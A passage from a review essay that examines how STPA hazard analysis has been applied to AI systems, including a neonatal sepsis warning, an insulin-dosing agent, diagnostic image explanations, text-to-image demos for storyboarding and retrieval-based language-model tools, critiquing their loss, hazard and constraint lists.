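The two case studies do not test the reply either. Jatho and colleagues describe the losses as "stakeholder-defined", but researchers wrote both lists, and the teams they describe included no patients, practising doctors, pharmacists or police. They say that the results depend heavily on who is on the team, and that the sociologist's involvement in the first study also benefited the second. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked machine-learning practitioners how they might use two safety-engineering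 methods, including STPA, to assess social and ethical risks, and concluded that the methods provide a valuable structure for such work. But the practitioners were imagining an analysis of their own products, and did not have to agree on a list of losses with the people those products affect.

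## Medical systems for sepsis warning, insulin dosing and diagnosis

Shalaleh Rismani, lead author of the 2022 study in which practitioners imagined using STPA, later applied the method to systems that other researchers were building. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) asked how STPA's four steps apply to AI and what analysts gain from them. They chose three systems with different kinds of model: a linear regression that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning agent that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. The insulin agent acts on the patient directly, without a doctor in between as there is in the sepsis system.

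### Two research projects and a guideline

Rismani carried out the analyses and the co-authors reviewed them. For the sepsis model, Rismani relied mainly on a published paper about the project and also talked to the people building the model. For the insulin agent, Rismani met regularly from February to August 2023 with two reinforcement-learning researchers, one of whom was developing dosing algorithms. The analyses list what patients, parents and doctors value, but Rismani and colleagues describe no interviews with any of them for these two cases.

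Neither system was being used to treat patients, so the analysts had no accidents to compare their hazards with. The Dutch hospital that developed the sepsis model ran it in "shadow mode", meaning that doctors did not use its predictions. The insulin agent, a Canadian project, was still at the research stage.

The three cases led to PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline that explains STPA to people who build machine-learning products. It keeps STPA's four steps. Analysts list about four to six losses, never more than ten. They then start with two to six hazards for each boundary, and write each hazard as a system, an unsafe condition and a link to the losses.

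The biggest change under PHASE is that analysts draw several boundaries around stages in a model's development and use, and analyse each stage separately. They choose the stages based on what the designers control, what information is available, and what regulators or company policy require the analysis to cover.

The guideline ends with the loss scenarios and does not cover writing safety requirements, which it places out of scope. This omission is considerable because requirements are what developers can act on, and Jatho and colleagues presented them as the main product of their analysis.

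Rismani and colleagues tried PHASE with graduate students and in workshops, and revised it in response to participants' comments. In its worked example, on the COMPAS score that US courts use to predict reoffending, the hazard "The judge misuses the system" still almost repeats the hazard before it and has no linked loss, although the guideline requires one.

### A warning for premature babies

Late-onset sepsis is a dangerous infection that appears after a baby's first week. Its early signs resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often confirm it only when it is well advanced. Doctors therefore tend to prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, which can harm babies who do not have sepsis. The model is meant to raise an alarm before a doctor would suspect anything.

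The full analysis names five losses:

- the baby's life or health
- time
- the reputation of the doctors and hospital
- the patient's privacy
- the quality of care and of the technology

The first of these includes both late diagnosis and needless antibiotics, so the list covers errors in both directions, as the one for the painkiller pump does. The paper's summary table omits quality.

The analysts drew three boundaries for this system and three for the insulin agent:

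| System | Boundary | Sample hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Data collection and processing | Training data are mislabelled; data contain features that exist because a doctor already suspected sepsis |
| Sepsis warning | Model development and evaluation | Model does not meet performance requirements; output is not interpretable |
| Sepsis warning | Clinical use | Doctor misunderstands the output; doctor diagnoses sepsis too late |
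| Insulin dosing | Design of the model | Model gives too large or too small a dose in simulation |
| Insulin dosing | Operation in an artificial pancreas | Device gives the patient too large or too small a dose |
| Insulin dosing | Patient care | Doctor misdiagnoses the patient's condition; doctor cannot monitor the patient |

The hazard about a doctor's earlier suspicion is the most useful on the sepsis list. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and watch the baby more closely, which leaves traces in the records. A model trained on those records may learn to detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the infection. It would then score well on past cases but raise the alarm only when the doctor was already worried, so it would be useless as an early warning. An analyst can find this problem without knowing the finished model by asking how each feature got into the data.

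For clinical use, Rismani and colleagues found 12 unsafe control actions involving the doctor's order for a blood test, the doctor's diagnosis and prescription, and the alarm itself. The system might fail to raise an alarm, raise one late, raise a false one, or raise too many. Frequent false alarms can lead doctors to ignore the alerts or switch them off, and a real case then goes unnoticed. Making the alarm more sensitive could therefore lead a hospital to catch fewer infections, even though the model would catch more when tested alone.

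### Insulin with no doctor in the loop

Some people with diabetes already use an artificial pancreas, a device that measures glucose and injects insulin automatically. The Canadian researchers want a reinforcement-learning agent to adjust the dose to each person, partly for fairness. Clinical trials often exclude people with other illnesses and people from minority groups, so doses based on those trials may suit them less well.

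The losses are death or injury, reduced quality of life, reduced efficiency and lost money. The insulin-dosing device itself has two hazards, a dose larger than the patient needs at that moment and a dose smaller than the patient needs. These are clear and directly concern the patient, but they would be easier to monitor if defined as a state of the patient, such as blood glucose outside a safe range while the device is in control. An observer can measure that without understanding the controller, as with a vehicle's minimum distance.

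The same two hazards work less well for the design stage, because the doses go to simulated patients and nobody can suffer an overdose. The danger at that stage is that developers will release a model that overdoses certain kinds of patient. Wording the hazard that way would direct attention to the decision to release the model.

In the control structure, the agent sets the dose and timing, the pump delivers the insulin, and a sensor sends the glucose level back to the agent. Rismani and colleagues identified 17 unsafe control actions and seven loss scenarios. Five of the scenarios concern the sensor or the pump, such as a blocked or damaged tube or a sensor that takes readings at the wrong rate, and would apply to any automatic pump. The other two are a badly designed reward function and "improper design and training" of the algorithm, which is too general to explain what would go wrong.

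The diagram gives the patient no direct way to send information to the pump or the agent, so a patient who feels faint from low blood sugar cannot tell the device. An obvious safety constraint would be that the patient must always be able to suspend insulin delivery, but the study does not go on to define constraints.

It also has no loss for unequal treatment, such as harm that falls mainly on one group, despite the project's motive. At the design stage, the analysts noted that a narrow training environment might leave out under-represented patients and lead to poor dosing for them. But they linked every hazard in the insulin case to all four losses, so the links do not show which hazards matter for which harm.

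### When an adviser becomes a controller

A false alarm can harm a baby only if a doctor acts on it, and a missed alarm only if the doctor also misses the infection, so most of the scenarios for clinical use concern trust, misunderstanding and habit. A wrong insulin dose reaches the patient within the same control loop, and the insulin device's scenarios concern sensors, pumps and the algorithm. Rismani and colleagues found no unsafe control action in that loop that was directly social or ethical.

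The boundary around patient care included the social dangers, such as a doctor prescribing the device to an unsuitable patient or a caregiver misreading its alerts. An analysis that covered only the device would have missed them.

Whether a system is an adviser or a controller also depends on the hospital's rules. Rismani and colleagues drew the sepsis system twice. In one diagram, doctors may ignore the alarm, so they are at the top and the alarm is feedback. In the other, the hospital requires doctors to use the alarm, so the warning system is above them and the alarm is a control action. A change in hospital policy would therefore require revising the analysis, even if the model stayed the same. The prescription drug score is close to the second arrangement, because most states require doctors to check it.

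Rismani and colleagues argue that auditing the model or the data alone would not reveal the hazard that a clinician misdiagnoses the patient. A model could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a death if a doctor trusted it too much. This is a good argument, but they did not test it by having a second team analyze the sepsis model with a different method.

### Three kinds of loss

Rismani and colleagues sorted the losses in all their cases into three kinds:

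- Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones: death, injury, and damage to property or the environment.
- Performance-related losses arise when a system does not perform as people expect, or when someone loses money or reputation. The doctor's lost time and credibility are examples.
- Sociotechnical losses are harms to people or groups that fit neither of the other kinds, such as a loss of privacy or of a patient's comfort and autonomy.

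The typology is mainly useful as a checklist for finding losses beyond "death or injury." PHASE recommends identifying further losses through regulations, published taxonomies of algorithmic harm, and research with affected communities.

Performance-related losses are the weakest category in the typology. The guideline's examples include a loss of user engagement and a loss of venture capital. These fit STPA's definition of a loss because investors are stakeholders too, but the typology has no way to rank an investor's money against a baby's life. The guideline also ties these losses to measures such as accuracy, which describe a model rather than something a stakeholder values.

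The checklist also did not prevent the sepsis analysis from omitting equity, and privacy is the only sociotechnical loss in that analysis. In one loss scenario, developers tune the model for overall accuracy and it treats some groups of patients unfairly. The analysts connected this to "equity (L5)", but the fifth loss on their list is quality. STPA is meant to be repeated, so they could have added an equity loss after finding the unfair outcome in the fourth step.

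### Hazards that describe the model

The hazards from the sepsis model's development include that the model "does not meet performance requirements" and that it is "not interpretable". Both read like component failures, which the handbook rules out as hazards.

These hazards are partly defensible because Rismani and colleagues drew this boundary around the development process. The model is the product of that process, so a bad model is a state of the whole system under analysis. But neither hazard refers to a baby, while even the hazard for TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance device, refers to a near collision.

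The hazard about performance is also circular, because a hazard analysis should help people decide what performance the model needs. A model could meet a requirement for overall accuracy by almost never raising an alarm, because at any given hour most of the babies do not have sepsis.

The phrase "not interpretable" does not specify who should be able to interpret the model. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its developers can see exactly how it reached a score. Rismani and colleagues describe linear models as interpretable, but a doctor who sees only an alarm may still not know what triggered it. Using a model that developers can interpret does not prevent that misunderstanding, which appears separately among the hazards of clinical use.

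The other three hazards on the development list are failures to properly evaluate the model's performance, its interpretability, and its privacy and fairness. In STPA terms, these are "not given" unsafe control actions by the developers.

The hazards from the three boundaries form one chain. Mislabelled data produce a poor model, the model misleads the doctor, and the doctor diagnoses sepsis too late. Two hazards for the whole system would cover most of this chain: a baby with sepsis goes without treatment, or a baby without sepsis receives antibiotics. The other hazards would then appear as causes in the third and fourth steps of STPA. Only the privacy hazard would need to be listed separately.

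Separate lists are practical because each team receives the hazards it can act on. Rismani and colleagues also argue that analysts still consider the whole system, because the boundaries share control actions and feedback. The links in the sepsis case suggest that they sometimes did not. The analysts linked mislabelled training data to loss of life, but they linked too small a training set only to losses of time and quality. A model trained on data from too few babies could miss an infection, just as one trained on wrong labels could.

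### Three kinds of unsafe control action

Rismani and colleagues kept the handbook's four types of unsafe control action and also grouped their results into three kinds. The first kind, functional, comes from a malfunctioning controller, such as a pump that does not release the insulin. The second comes from poor design decisions or misuse, as when the data team selects the wrong clinical variables. The third comes from poor communication or coordination, as when developers receive incomplete safety requirements or get them too late to act on.

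The handbook's four types classify how a command is wrong, whereas "malfunction" and "poor communication" are reasons it went wrong, which analysts identify in the fourth step. The grouping still has merit, because in many AI projects the dangerous command is a decision made in an office months before anyone uses the model, and its timing in seconds is irrelevant.

In the fourth step they report one class of loss scenario that they consider unique to AI, in which retraining or updates change a model's behaviour, or people put it to new uses, and the safeguards do not keep up. This is less new than they suggest, because conventional software also gets updated and put to new uses. But an engineer who edits ordinary code can usually see which functions the edit touches, while retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. A hazard analysis of a learned model therefore goes out of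 date faster.

### What developers do not control

Across the cases, the people Rismani and colleagues consulted said they had limited insight into what their models had learned and limited control over it. Developers choose the data, the architecture, the measures of success and how the output reaches a user, but not what the model learns from these choices. The handbook advises drawing the boundary around what designers can control, so Rismani and colleagues drew theirs around people and processes rather than the model alone.

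This settles where to put the boundary but doesn't describe what is inside the model. In the insulin case the model is a controller, so an STPA analyst needs to describe its control algorithm and process model. Rismani and colleagues suggest treating an agent's reward model as its control algorithm and its map of the environment as its process model.

The agent chooses each dose using the policy it learned in training. The reward is readable, but it only shaped that policy. An agent could earn a high reward on simulated patients and still overdose a real patient who differs from them. If an analyst writes the reward into the diagram as the dosing rule, the diagram shows what the developers wanted and no longer shows that the actual rule is unknown.

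Rismani and colleagues concluded in October 2024 that STPA's concepts and steps "readily apply" to AI with a few adaptations. Their 2026 revision puts more weight on differences between types of model, and they write that opacity, autonomy and complex outputs call for targeted changes. The medical cases partly support this. The insulin agent is the more opaque of the two models, yet its hazards were the easiest to state because its one task produces a measurable dose. Opacity caused trouble only in the fourth step, where the analysts had to explain why the agent might choose a wrong dose.

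The paper acknowledges that its three cases cannot represent all of AI and that none involved an AI agent that carries out tasks on its own. It also notes that describing every relationship as control and feedback fits poorly when people decide things together, as doctors and nurses often do. Because the results depend on the analyst's values, the paper recommends that several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists, although this was not done in the study itself.

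### Explaining a diagnosis to the doctor

Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, analysed software that examines medical images and proposes a diagnosis, which a doctor must then check. They drew the boundary around the interaction between the doctor and the software. Their diagram shows imaging equipment, treatment and the patient only as context, and they excluded poor data and failures of the algorithm. Rismani and colleagues analysed the whole development process, so this study covers roughly the last of their three stages in more detail.

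Its four losses are harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment decisions, loss of the clinician's trust in the system, and inaccurate or unreliable diagnoses. Only harm to the patient is clearly a loss in the handbook's sense. Wrong diagnoses and wrong treatment are causes of that harm. Losing the clinician's trust is bad only if the system deserves that trust, and would protect patients if the system is often wrong.

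The five hazards are:

1. The clinician relies too heavily on the system.
2. The clinician is biased against algorithms.
3. The system's explanations are inconsistent or unclear.
4. Communication between clinician and system breaks down.
5. The clinician's understanding and the system's output do not match.

Almost all of these hazards are causes, like the handbook's "operator is distracted". This creates a problem when Hagiwara and colleagues invert them into constraints. The fifth becomes a rule that the clinician's understanding must align with the system's outputs, which, taken literally, requires a doctor to agree with a wrong diagnosis. If they had started from a patient with melanoma who goes untreated, the constraint would have been that a doctor must be able to detect and overrule a wrong output.

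Hagiwara and colleagues derived six design guidelines from 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. Explanations should be clear, and the system should show its status and its confidence. Doctors should be able to ask for more explanation. The design should discourage both blind acceptance and blanket rejection. Different explanations of the same diagnosis should agree, or the screen should point out that they don't. The screen should not overload the doctor. A table links each guideline to the unsafe control actions it addresses, so a designer can see why the guideline is there, but the table covers only 11 of the 12 actions.

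Hagiwara and colleagues also built a prototype screen that displays the diagnosis, a confidence score, several explanations, a score for how well the explanations agree, and a summary written by a language model. The language model is also opaque, and opacity was the original problem with the system. They recognise that doctors might rely on the summary and skip the explanations. But their control structure omits the language model, so the analysis contains no unsafe control actions for it.

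### How well the explanations agreed

Researchers have developed many techniques for explaining an image network's output, and these can contradict one another. Hagiwara and colleagues proposed using such contradictions to warn the doctor to look more carefully at a diagnosis.

They tested the idea on 40 images of moles and melanomas, classified with AlexNet, an image network from 2012. They measured agreement within two pairs of techniques. The first pair, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, maps the parts of the image that influenced the result. To score two maps, they divided the area that both highlighted by the area that at least one highlighted, so identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. The second pair, TCAV and an adapted form of SHAP, rates how much each of a set of human-defined concepts contributed to the result. They scored these ratings by cosine similarity, which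 is 1 when two lists of ratings have the same proportions. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as high agreement and 0.4 or less as low.

| Type of explanation | Mean agreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Image maps | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Concepts | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The image maps mostly highlighted different areas. For comparison, two random sets of pixels, each covering a quarter of the image, would score about 0.14. The concept ratings agreed better on average but varied widely, and some images scored below 0.50. The two averages are on different scales, so the gap between them does not by itself show that concepts are more reliable explanations.

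The maps' low scores undermine the warning. Their mean was 0.13 with so little variance that at least four images in five must have fallen below the 0.4 threshold. A screen that followed this rule would show doctors a warning for nearly every patient, and they would learn to ignore the warnings, as Rismani and colleagues feared would happen with the sepsis alarm.

The study's example has the same problem. The network classified a harmless but atypical mole as melanoma with high confidence, and the maps' agreement score was 0.363. Hagiwara and colleagues present this as a low score that would prompt the doctor to check again. But it is roughly two standard deviations above the average, so the maps agreed unusually well on this image, and a warning based on unusual disagreement would not have been triggered.

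The warning would be useful only if diagnoses with low agreement were more likely to be wrong. Hagiwara and colleagues inspected the images with low agreement and found that many were ambiguous or complex, which is encouraging, but they did not report whether the network made more mistakes on them. They also point out that explanations can agree while all reflecting the same error, and that disagreement does not prove a diagnosis wrong.

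The study therefore did little to make the network less opaque to a doctor. Its clearest result is that a doctor who saw only one of the two maps would get a definite-looking answer that the other map usually contradicted. Inconsistent explanations, which the study lists as a hazard, were present on most of the images. No clinicians took part in the test, and Hagiwara and colleagues plan user studies. The most informative one would give doctors the same images with and without the agreement score and count how many of the network's errors they catch.

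## Text-to-image models used for storyboarding

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description of almost anything. This makes it hard for analysts to say what the system is for, as STPA's first step requires. Practitioners raised this problem with Rismani and colleagues in 2022, questioning how the method would work for systems with many applications or no defined one, such as text-to-image models.

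Rismani and colleagues used text-to-image models as the third case in their later study of STPA and AI. They looked at demo platforms in general (the public websites where people try out the models) rather than one company's product. But they assumed a specific user, a filmmaker who needs a storyboard, which is a series of pictures that shows a client how a planned video will look.

Most of the analysis comes from an earlier paper, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which applied both STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to the same case. FMEA is an older method that examines how each part of a system could fail.

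### Fifteen artists and eight developers

The evidence consists of eight one-hour interviews and a workshop. The interviewees were researchers, software engineers and managers who had built, evaluated or released text-to-image models. The 15 workshop participants discussed their creative work, the harms they saw in the models and ways to reduce them. The lead analyst then spent 10 to 12 hours on the STPA for each system boundary.

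Shelby, Rismani and Rostamzadeh (2024), in *Generative AI in Creative Practice*, describe what appears to be the same workshop. They began recruiting artists with help from Google Arts and Culture in October 2022, just after OpenAI's DALL-E 2 opened to the public. The artists came from ten countries, including Kenya, India and Zimbabwe, but all of them already used text-to-image models in their work, so illustrators who refused to use the models were excluded.

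### From the training data to the client's video

The first boundary covers data processing, from when developers have identified their source datasets to when a dataset is ready for training. It excludes how the sources were obtained, so the analysis doesn't examine whether artists agreed to the use of their pictures.

The second boundary covers integrating the model into a demo. Rismani and colleagues assumed the demo has two filters, one that checks prompts for adult content and one that checks the finished images. The third boundary covers use and contains the client, the filmmaker, the demo, the video and its viewers.

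In their 2026 revision, Rismani and colleagues explain that they made the third boundary so narrow because a boundary around "use of the demo" would be too vague for analysts to tell whether anyone inside it could control a given hazard. For a specific video, someone can control the hazard because the filmmaker chooses the prompts, the filters block some of them, and someone decides whether to publish.

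But this boundary assumes a cooperative user. The filmmaker wants a good video and would probably follow a rule against misleading viewers, but someone using the same demo to humiliate an ex-partner would not. To account for that person, analysts would have to include malicious users in the worst-case environment and put the safeguards in the demo itself, inside the second boundary.

### Whose losses they are

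Rismani and colleagues used the same six losses for all three boundaries. They derived them from the values that the artists and developers had emphasised:

- Creativity, which the artists named.
- Diversity in the generated images. Both groups wanted to serve a diverse audience.
- Accessibility, meaning who can use the systems. This came from the artists.
- Efficiency, which mattered to both groups.
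- Quality, which the developers named.
- Reputation. The artists were concerned about their own, and the developers about their team's and company's.

None of these is a safety-critical loss such as death or injury, but some are still serious. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), 13 queer artists tried GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 in a workshop and struggled to use them because of the norms built into the models. That experience fits under diversity and accessibility, but a list limited to physical harm would exclude it.

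Reputation is a less satisfactory entry because it combines the company's interests with the filmmaker's, and the two can conflict. A company can protect its reputation by blocking every doubtful prompt, but a filmmaker whose prompts it blocks may then miss a deadline and lose a client's trust. Because the analysis treats both reputations as a single loss, it cannot show that the company gained at the filmmaker's expense.

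The larger problem is that nobody represented the people who might appear in a picture without their consent, or artists who had lost work to the models. The public appears as a stakeholder in the third boundary, but the listed values all come from people who make the images or the models.

### Fake pictures of real people

The following table gives the nine hazards and their links to the losses, as they stand in the revised study.

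| Boundary | Hazard | Linked losses |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Text and images in the training data are poorly matched or of low quality | Creativity, efficiency, quality, reputation |
| Data | Training data contain harmful content | Diversity, accessibility, reputation |
| Data | Training data are not diverse | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, reputation |
| Integration | Image does not match the prompt | All except diversity |
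| Integration | System cannot generate an image | All except quality |
| Integration | System generates an unsafe image, such as one with adult content | Diversity, accessibility, quality, reputation |
| Use | Artist cannot create a video | Creativity, accessibility, reputation |
| Use | Video does not meet the client's requirements | Creativity, accessibility, quality, reputation |
| Use | Video spreads false and harmful information | Diversity, accessibility, quality, reputation |

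*Beyond the ML Model* lists unsafe images as a hazard and names non-consensual sexual imagery among the harms its analysis uncovered. The losses linked to this hazard are diversity, accessibility, quality and the reputation of the artist or the company. If someone used a demo to make a sexual image of a real woman, the harm to her privacy, dignity and mental health would not count as a loss in this analysis.

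A fake photograph of a politician being arrested is even harder to match to a hazard in the table. It would pass both filters because it contains no adult content, and it fits only the last hazard, and only if it ends up in the filmmaker's video. Yet *Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports a survey in which the leading concern was the use of generated pictures for deepfakes, fake news and manipulating opinion.

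The choice of storyboarding explains part of the gap. A filmmaker planning an advertisement has little reason to fake an arrest, and a storyboard may never leave the client's office. But storyboarding can't explain the gap for the second boundary, which has the same six losses even though it concerns a demo "for public and creative use" that anyone can open.

It also doesn't explain why the list omits harms that storyboarding itself could cause. A filmmaker who generates a storyboard may no longer pay an illustrator to draw one. Respondents in *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) feared that people would use generated images as a cheap alternative to commissioning an artist. One respondent, an artist, described people putting an artist's name in a prompt, without consent, to imitate that artist's work. A filmmaker could easily do both, but the list includes neither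 illustrators' income nor artists' control over their own style.

The choice of participants is a better explanation. According to Shelby and colleagues, the artists in the workshop tended to think the models themselves were being harmed, by engineers who removed their glitches and by product policies that limited what the models could do. People with that view will naturally mention creativity and access. The hazards partly reflect this view too. A filter that correctly refuses to make the sexual image puts the system in the state "cannot generate an image", which counts as a hazard and is linked to five losses, while making the image is linked to four. The number of links does not measure severity, but a hazard that includes every correct refusal needs rewording, for example as "system cannot generate an image for a legitimate request".

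A team that had listed harm to the people depicted as a loss would probably have asked how those people could report an image and have it removed. The control structure for the demo has no feedback from them to anyone. The missing losses matter less for the filters, because the later steps of STPA would still identify those from the hazard.

### From a filter threshold to a loss

The analysis of the demo is more useful on how safeguards go wrong inside a company. A prompt filter typically works by giving each prompt a score and blocking those above a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the filter blocks harmless prompts, and if it is too high, harmful ones get through. In the control structure, a "responsible ML team" sets the threshold, while a separate product team adapts the model. Rismani and colleagues found 16 unsafe control actions in this part of the system, one of which gives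 the following chain:

1. Control action: the responsible ML team sets the threshold of the prompt filter.
2. Unsafe control action: the team does not update the threshold for the new product, so the demo runs with an old one.
3. Loss scenario: the team is short of time, nobody is sure who is in charge of the setting, or the team lacks the technical knowledge to change it. The old threshold may have suited a different use.
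4. Hazard: the system cannot generate an image, or it generates an unsafe one.
5. Loss: a filter that is too strict costs the filmmaker creativity and efficiency, and can shut out people whose ordinary vocabulary it blocks. One that is too lenient damages the company's reputation.

For example, a filmmaker planning a video for a maternity hospital might find that the filter rejects every prompt about breastfeeding, because its threshold came from a children's product. The filmmaker might blame the model, although the cause was that nobody had chosen a threshold for storyboarding.

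The chain is persuasive because a company could check each link. It also suggests a safety constraint: the team must test the threshold on prompts typical of a new product before release. The neighbouring entry in the table, that the team provides "inappropriate filter thresholds", is weaker because it covers two opposite errors. Inverting it would produce a rule against inappropriate thresholds, and the team would not know whether to raise or lower its current one.

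The diagram also showed a missing feedback loop. The product team adjusts the model but does not see the image filter's results, so the team would not know if the filter was rejecting a large share of the model's pictures.

### The same case with an older method

Unlike the sepsis and insulin cases, *Beyond the ML Model* compares STPA with FMEA. The same lead analyst applied both methods to each of the three boundaries, using the same interviews and workshop. FMEA yielded 47 failure modes (22, 14 and 11), and STPA yielded 47 unsafe control actions (22, 16 and 9).

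Much of the content also overlapped. Using both methods, Rismani and colleagues found that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. New words often come from marginalised groups, so a model trained on the remaining text might fail to draw what artists from those groups ask for. They knew of no earlier discussion of this problem.

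STPA's additional findings concerned people. In one, the responsible ML team gives its filtering requirements to the product team too late, which can lead to all three data hazards. FMEA missed this because it examined the filtering steps one at a time, and the delay occurs between two teams.

Unlike STPA, FMEA gave analysts a way to rank the results. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. A filter that misses some sensitive data scored 9 × 7 × 5 = 315. Having no filter at all scored 10 × 4 × 2 = 80, because it is less likely and easier to notice. The scores are guesses, but they help a team decide which failures to address first, which is hard to do with an unranked list of 47 unsafe control actions.

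One person led both analyses, which weakens the comparison. Ideas from one could have carried over to the other, so the overlap may be due more to the analyst than to the methods.

Neither method required examining the model's internals. Rismani and colleagues treated the model as a single unit and wrote that it would be challenging to divide its architecture into components or draw it as a control structure. Their results therefore apply to almost any image generator with filters around it, but can't be used to identify which prompts will make a particular model produce a demeaning stereotype.

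### Taking losses from a taxonomy of harms

An analyst could fill gaps in a list of losses by consulting a published taxonomy of harms, as the PHASE guideline recommends. The guideline cites the five-category taxonomy that the drug-score team used. The table compares those categories with the six losses, using examples from image generation.

| Category | Example | Covered by the six losses? |
|---|---|---|
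| Representational | Images repeat a demeaning stereotype | Partly, by diversity |
| Quality of service | Model works badly for prompts about some cultures | Yes, by accessibility and quality |
| Allocative | Illustrators lose commissions | No |
| Interpersonal | Someone makes a sexual image of a real person | No |
| Social system | Fake news pictures mislead voters | No |

The check takes a few minutes and exposes most of the gaps described above. Adding a loss for each uncovered category would bring the list to nine losses, within PHASE's limit of ten. The taxonomy could therefore have worked here as its defenders expect.

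But the taxonomy was already available to the analysts. A researcher presented it to the artists at the workshop, where five groups were each meant to take one category and list harms they could foresee. The analysts then built the list of losses from the values that participants had emphasised, and added none for the three uncovered categories. The 2026 revision keeps the same six losses.

Rismani and colleagues accept that PHASE cannot force analysts to be exhaustive, but they argue that writing the losses down first makes an omission "visible and open to challenge". This is a fair defence, since anyone who reads the six losses can see that they leave out the people in the pictures. However, somebody still has to raise the challenge, and the people left out do not usually take part in the analysis.

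Taxonomies are compiled from harms that researchers have already described, so they would not have included the problem with new English words. Entries such as "non-consensual sexual imagery" describe events, and the analyst must still state what the person loses. A taxonomy also does not determine how strict a filter should be, but listing the depicted person's privacy alongside the artist's creativity would at least require a company to justify its threshold to both people.

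## Language models in tools with a single task

As with image generators, analysts can't easily say what a language model is for, because people can ask it about almost anything. Many developers avoid this problem by building the model into a tool with one job. Analysts have applied STPA to a tool that answers questions about military orders, one that searches managers' reports for risks, and one that helps engineers carry out STPA itself.

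### Analysing a language model, or analysing with one

In much of the writing on STPA and language models, engineers ask a language model to carry out an STPA of something else, usually a conventional machine. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT look for unsafe control actions in an emergency braking system and a system that manages electricity demand. They compared its results with published analyses by human experts. After a single request with no further guidance, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the experts had found. When experts reviewed each answer before asking the next question, the resulting list contained all the unsafe control actions in the published analyses, as well as new ones.

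ChatGPT also did poorly at the first step. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) describes an attempt to have it identify hazards for a telecommunications satellite. Although ChatGPT had the STPA handbook, none of its first suggestions met the handbook's definition of a hazard. It proposed items such as a malfunction of the thermal control system, which is a component failure. Models have improved a great deal since, and the hazards a 2026 model wrote for the third tool come much closer to the right form.

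Analysts have to treat a language model's mistakes as possible causes of a loss when the model is part of the system, because those mistakes reach users. If the model only helps with the analysis, engineers can correct its mistakes in the document before they build anything. A model can fill both roles when the system is itself a tool for safety work. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, used STPA to identify risks in how such tools behave and how engineers interact with them.

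### Questions about a hundred-page order

Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, considered a tool that would save military planners time by answering questions about planning orders, which can each exceed 100 pages. Schulker gave the talk in January 2024 for the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the US Defense Department funds. Developers already had plenty of general advice on AI safety, and Schulker wanted to work out which of it mattered for a particular system. Schulker advised analysts to "start with a concrete LLM use case".

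The tool has three main parts. An embedding model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A retrieval agent uses the vectors to fetch passages that bear on the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation. Schulker's example runs from a loss to the constraints that should prevent it:

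- Loss: a planning decision based on faulty information.
- Hazard: the system returns a wrong answer.
- Behaviours that produce the hazard: faults in the embedding model, the retrieval of passages or the language model's response.
- Constraints: data curation, automated testing and a set interval for retraining.

The loss is defined one step before the outcomes a commander wants to avoid, which are soldiers' deaths and the failure of the mission. Its definition also includes its cause. As a result, a wrong position for friendly troops and a wrong date for a briefing count as the same loss. The hazard is better defined, at least when the orders contain the answer, because a reviewer can then check the tool's reply against them.

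Schulker's 17 unsafe control actions fall into five groups:

| Source | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|
| Embedding model | Gives an incorrect vector; gives it too late; gives none |
| Retrieval agent | Misses relevant records that exist; provides irrelevant ones; provides records too late; provides none |
| Language model | Gives a non-factual response; responds too late; does not respond; reveals information it is not intended to share |
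| Whole system and its interfaces | Input does not arrive from the external interface; output does not reach it; response comes too late; response is hard to use; unauthorised people get access |
| Human | Does not oversee the outputs |

Nine of the 17 entries concern something that arrives late or not at all, and would also apply to an ordinary database search. Many of the entries also need a hazard other than a wrong answer, because a planner may get no reply or an accurate plan may leak.

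Most of the entries lack the context that the handbook requires. "LLM provides response too late" doesn't specify what the response is too late for. "Non-factual response" doesn't cover a more awkward error, where every sentence is true but the answer leaves out an exception that appears 60 pages later.

The one entry about people would become a constraint that a human must oversee the outputs. It would be more useful to require the tool to display the passages behind each answer, because a planner who has to reread 100 pages to check an answer has saved no time.

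### What the published metrics did not measure

Schulker then compared the 17 unsafe control actions with the kinds of metrics published for language models. Some kinds were irrelevant to the losses. More importantly, the literature did not help measure "cyber and information security risks". A developer could therefore choose the model with the best published scores without knowing whether the tool would reveal a plan to someone who shouldn't see it.

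This is the talk's most useful result, and Schulker obtained it without looking inside any model. But part of the gap is unavoidable, because whether the planning tool leaks depends on which documents are in its database and who has access to them. No test of the language model alone could measure that.

Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, built on Schulker's talk in work for the Defense Department. They found that even experts struggled to list hazards "from a 'blank page'", so they wrote six general scenarios for any tool of this design:

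- A malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content.
- A user puts the tool to an unauthorised use.
- The tool produces unacceptable content in response to a harmless request.
- Output of unacceptable quality goes undetected.
- The user cannot correct such output.
- The user relies on the tool too much or too little.

They matched each scenario with tests that require different amounts of access. Testers who can use only the finished system can attack its safeguards or watch how users handle bad answers. Those with more access can also check whether the retrieval component finds the right passages.

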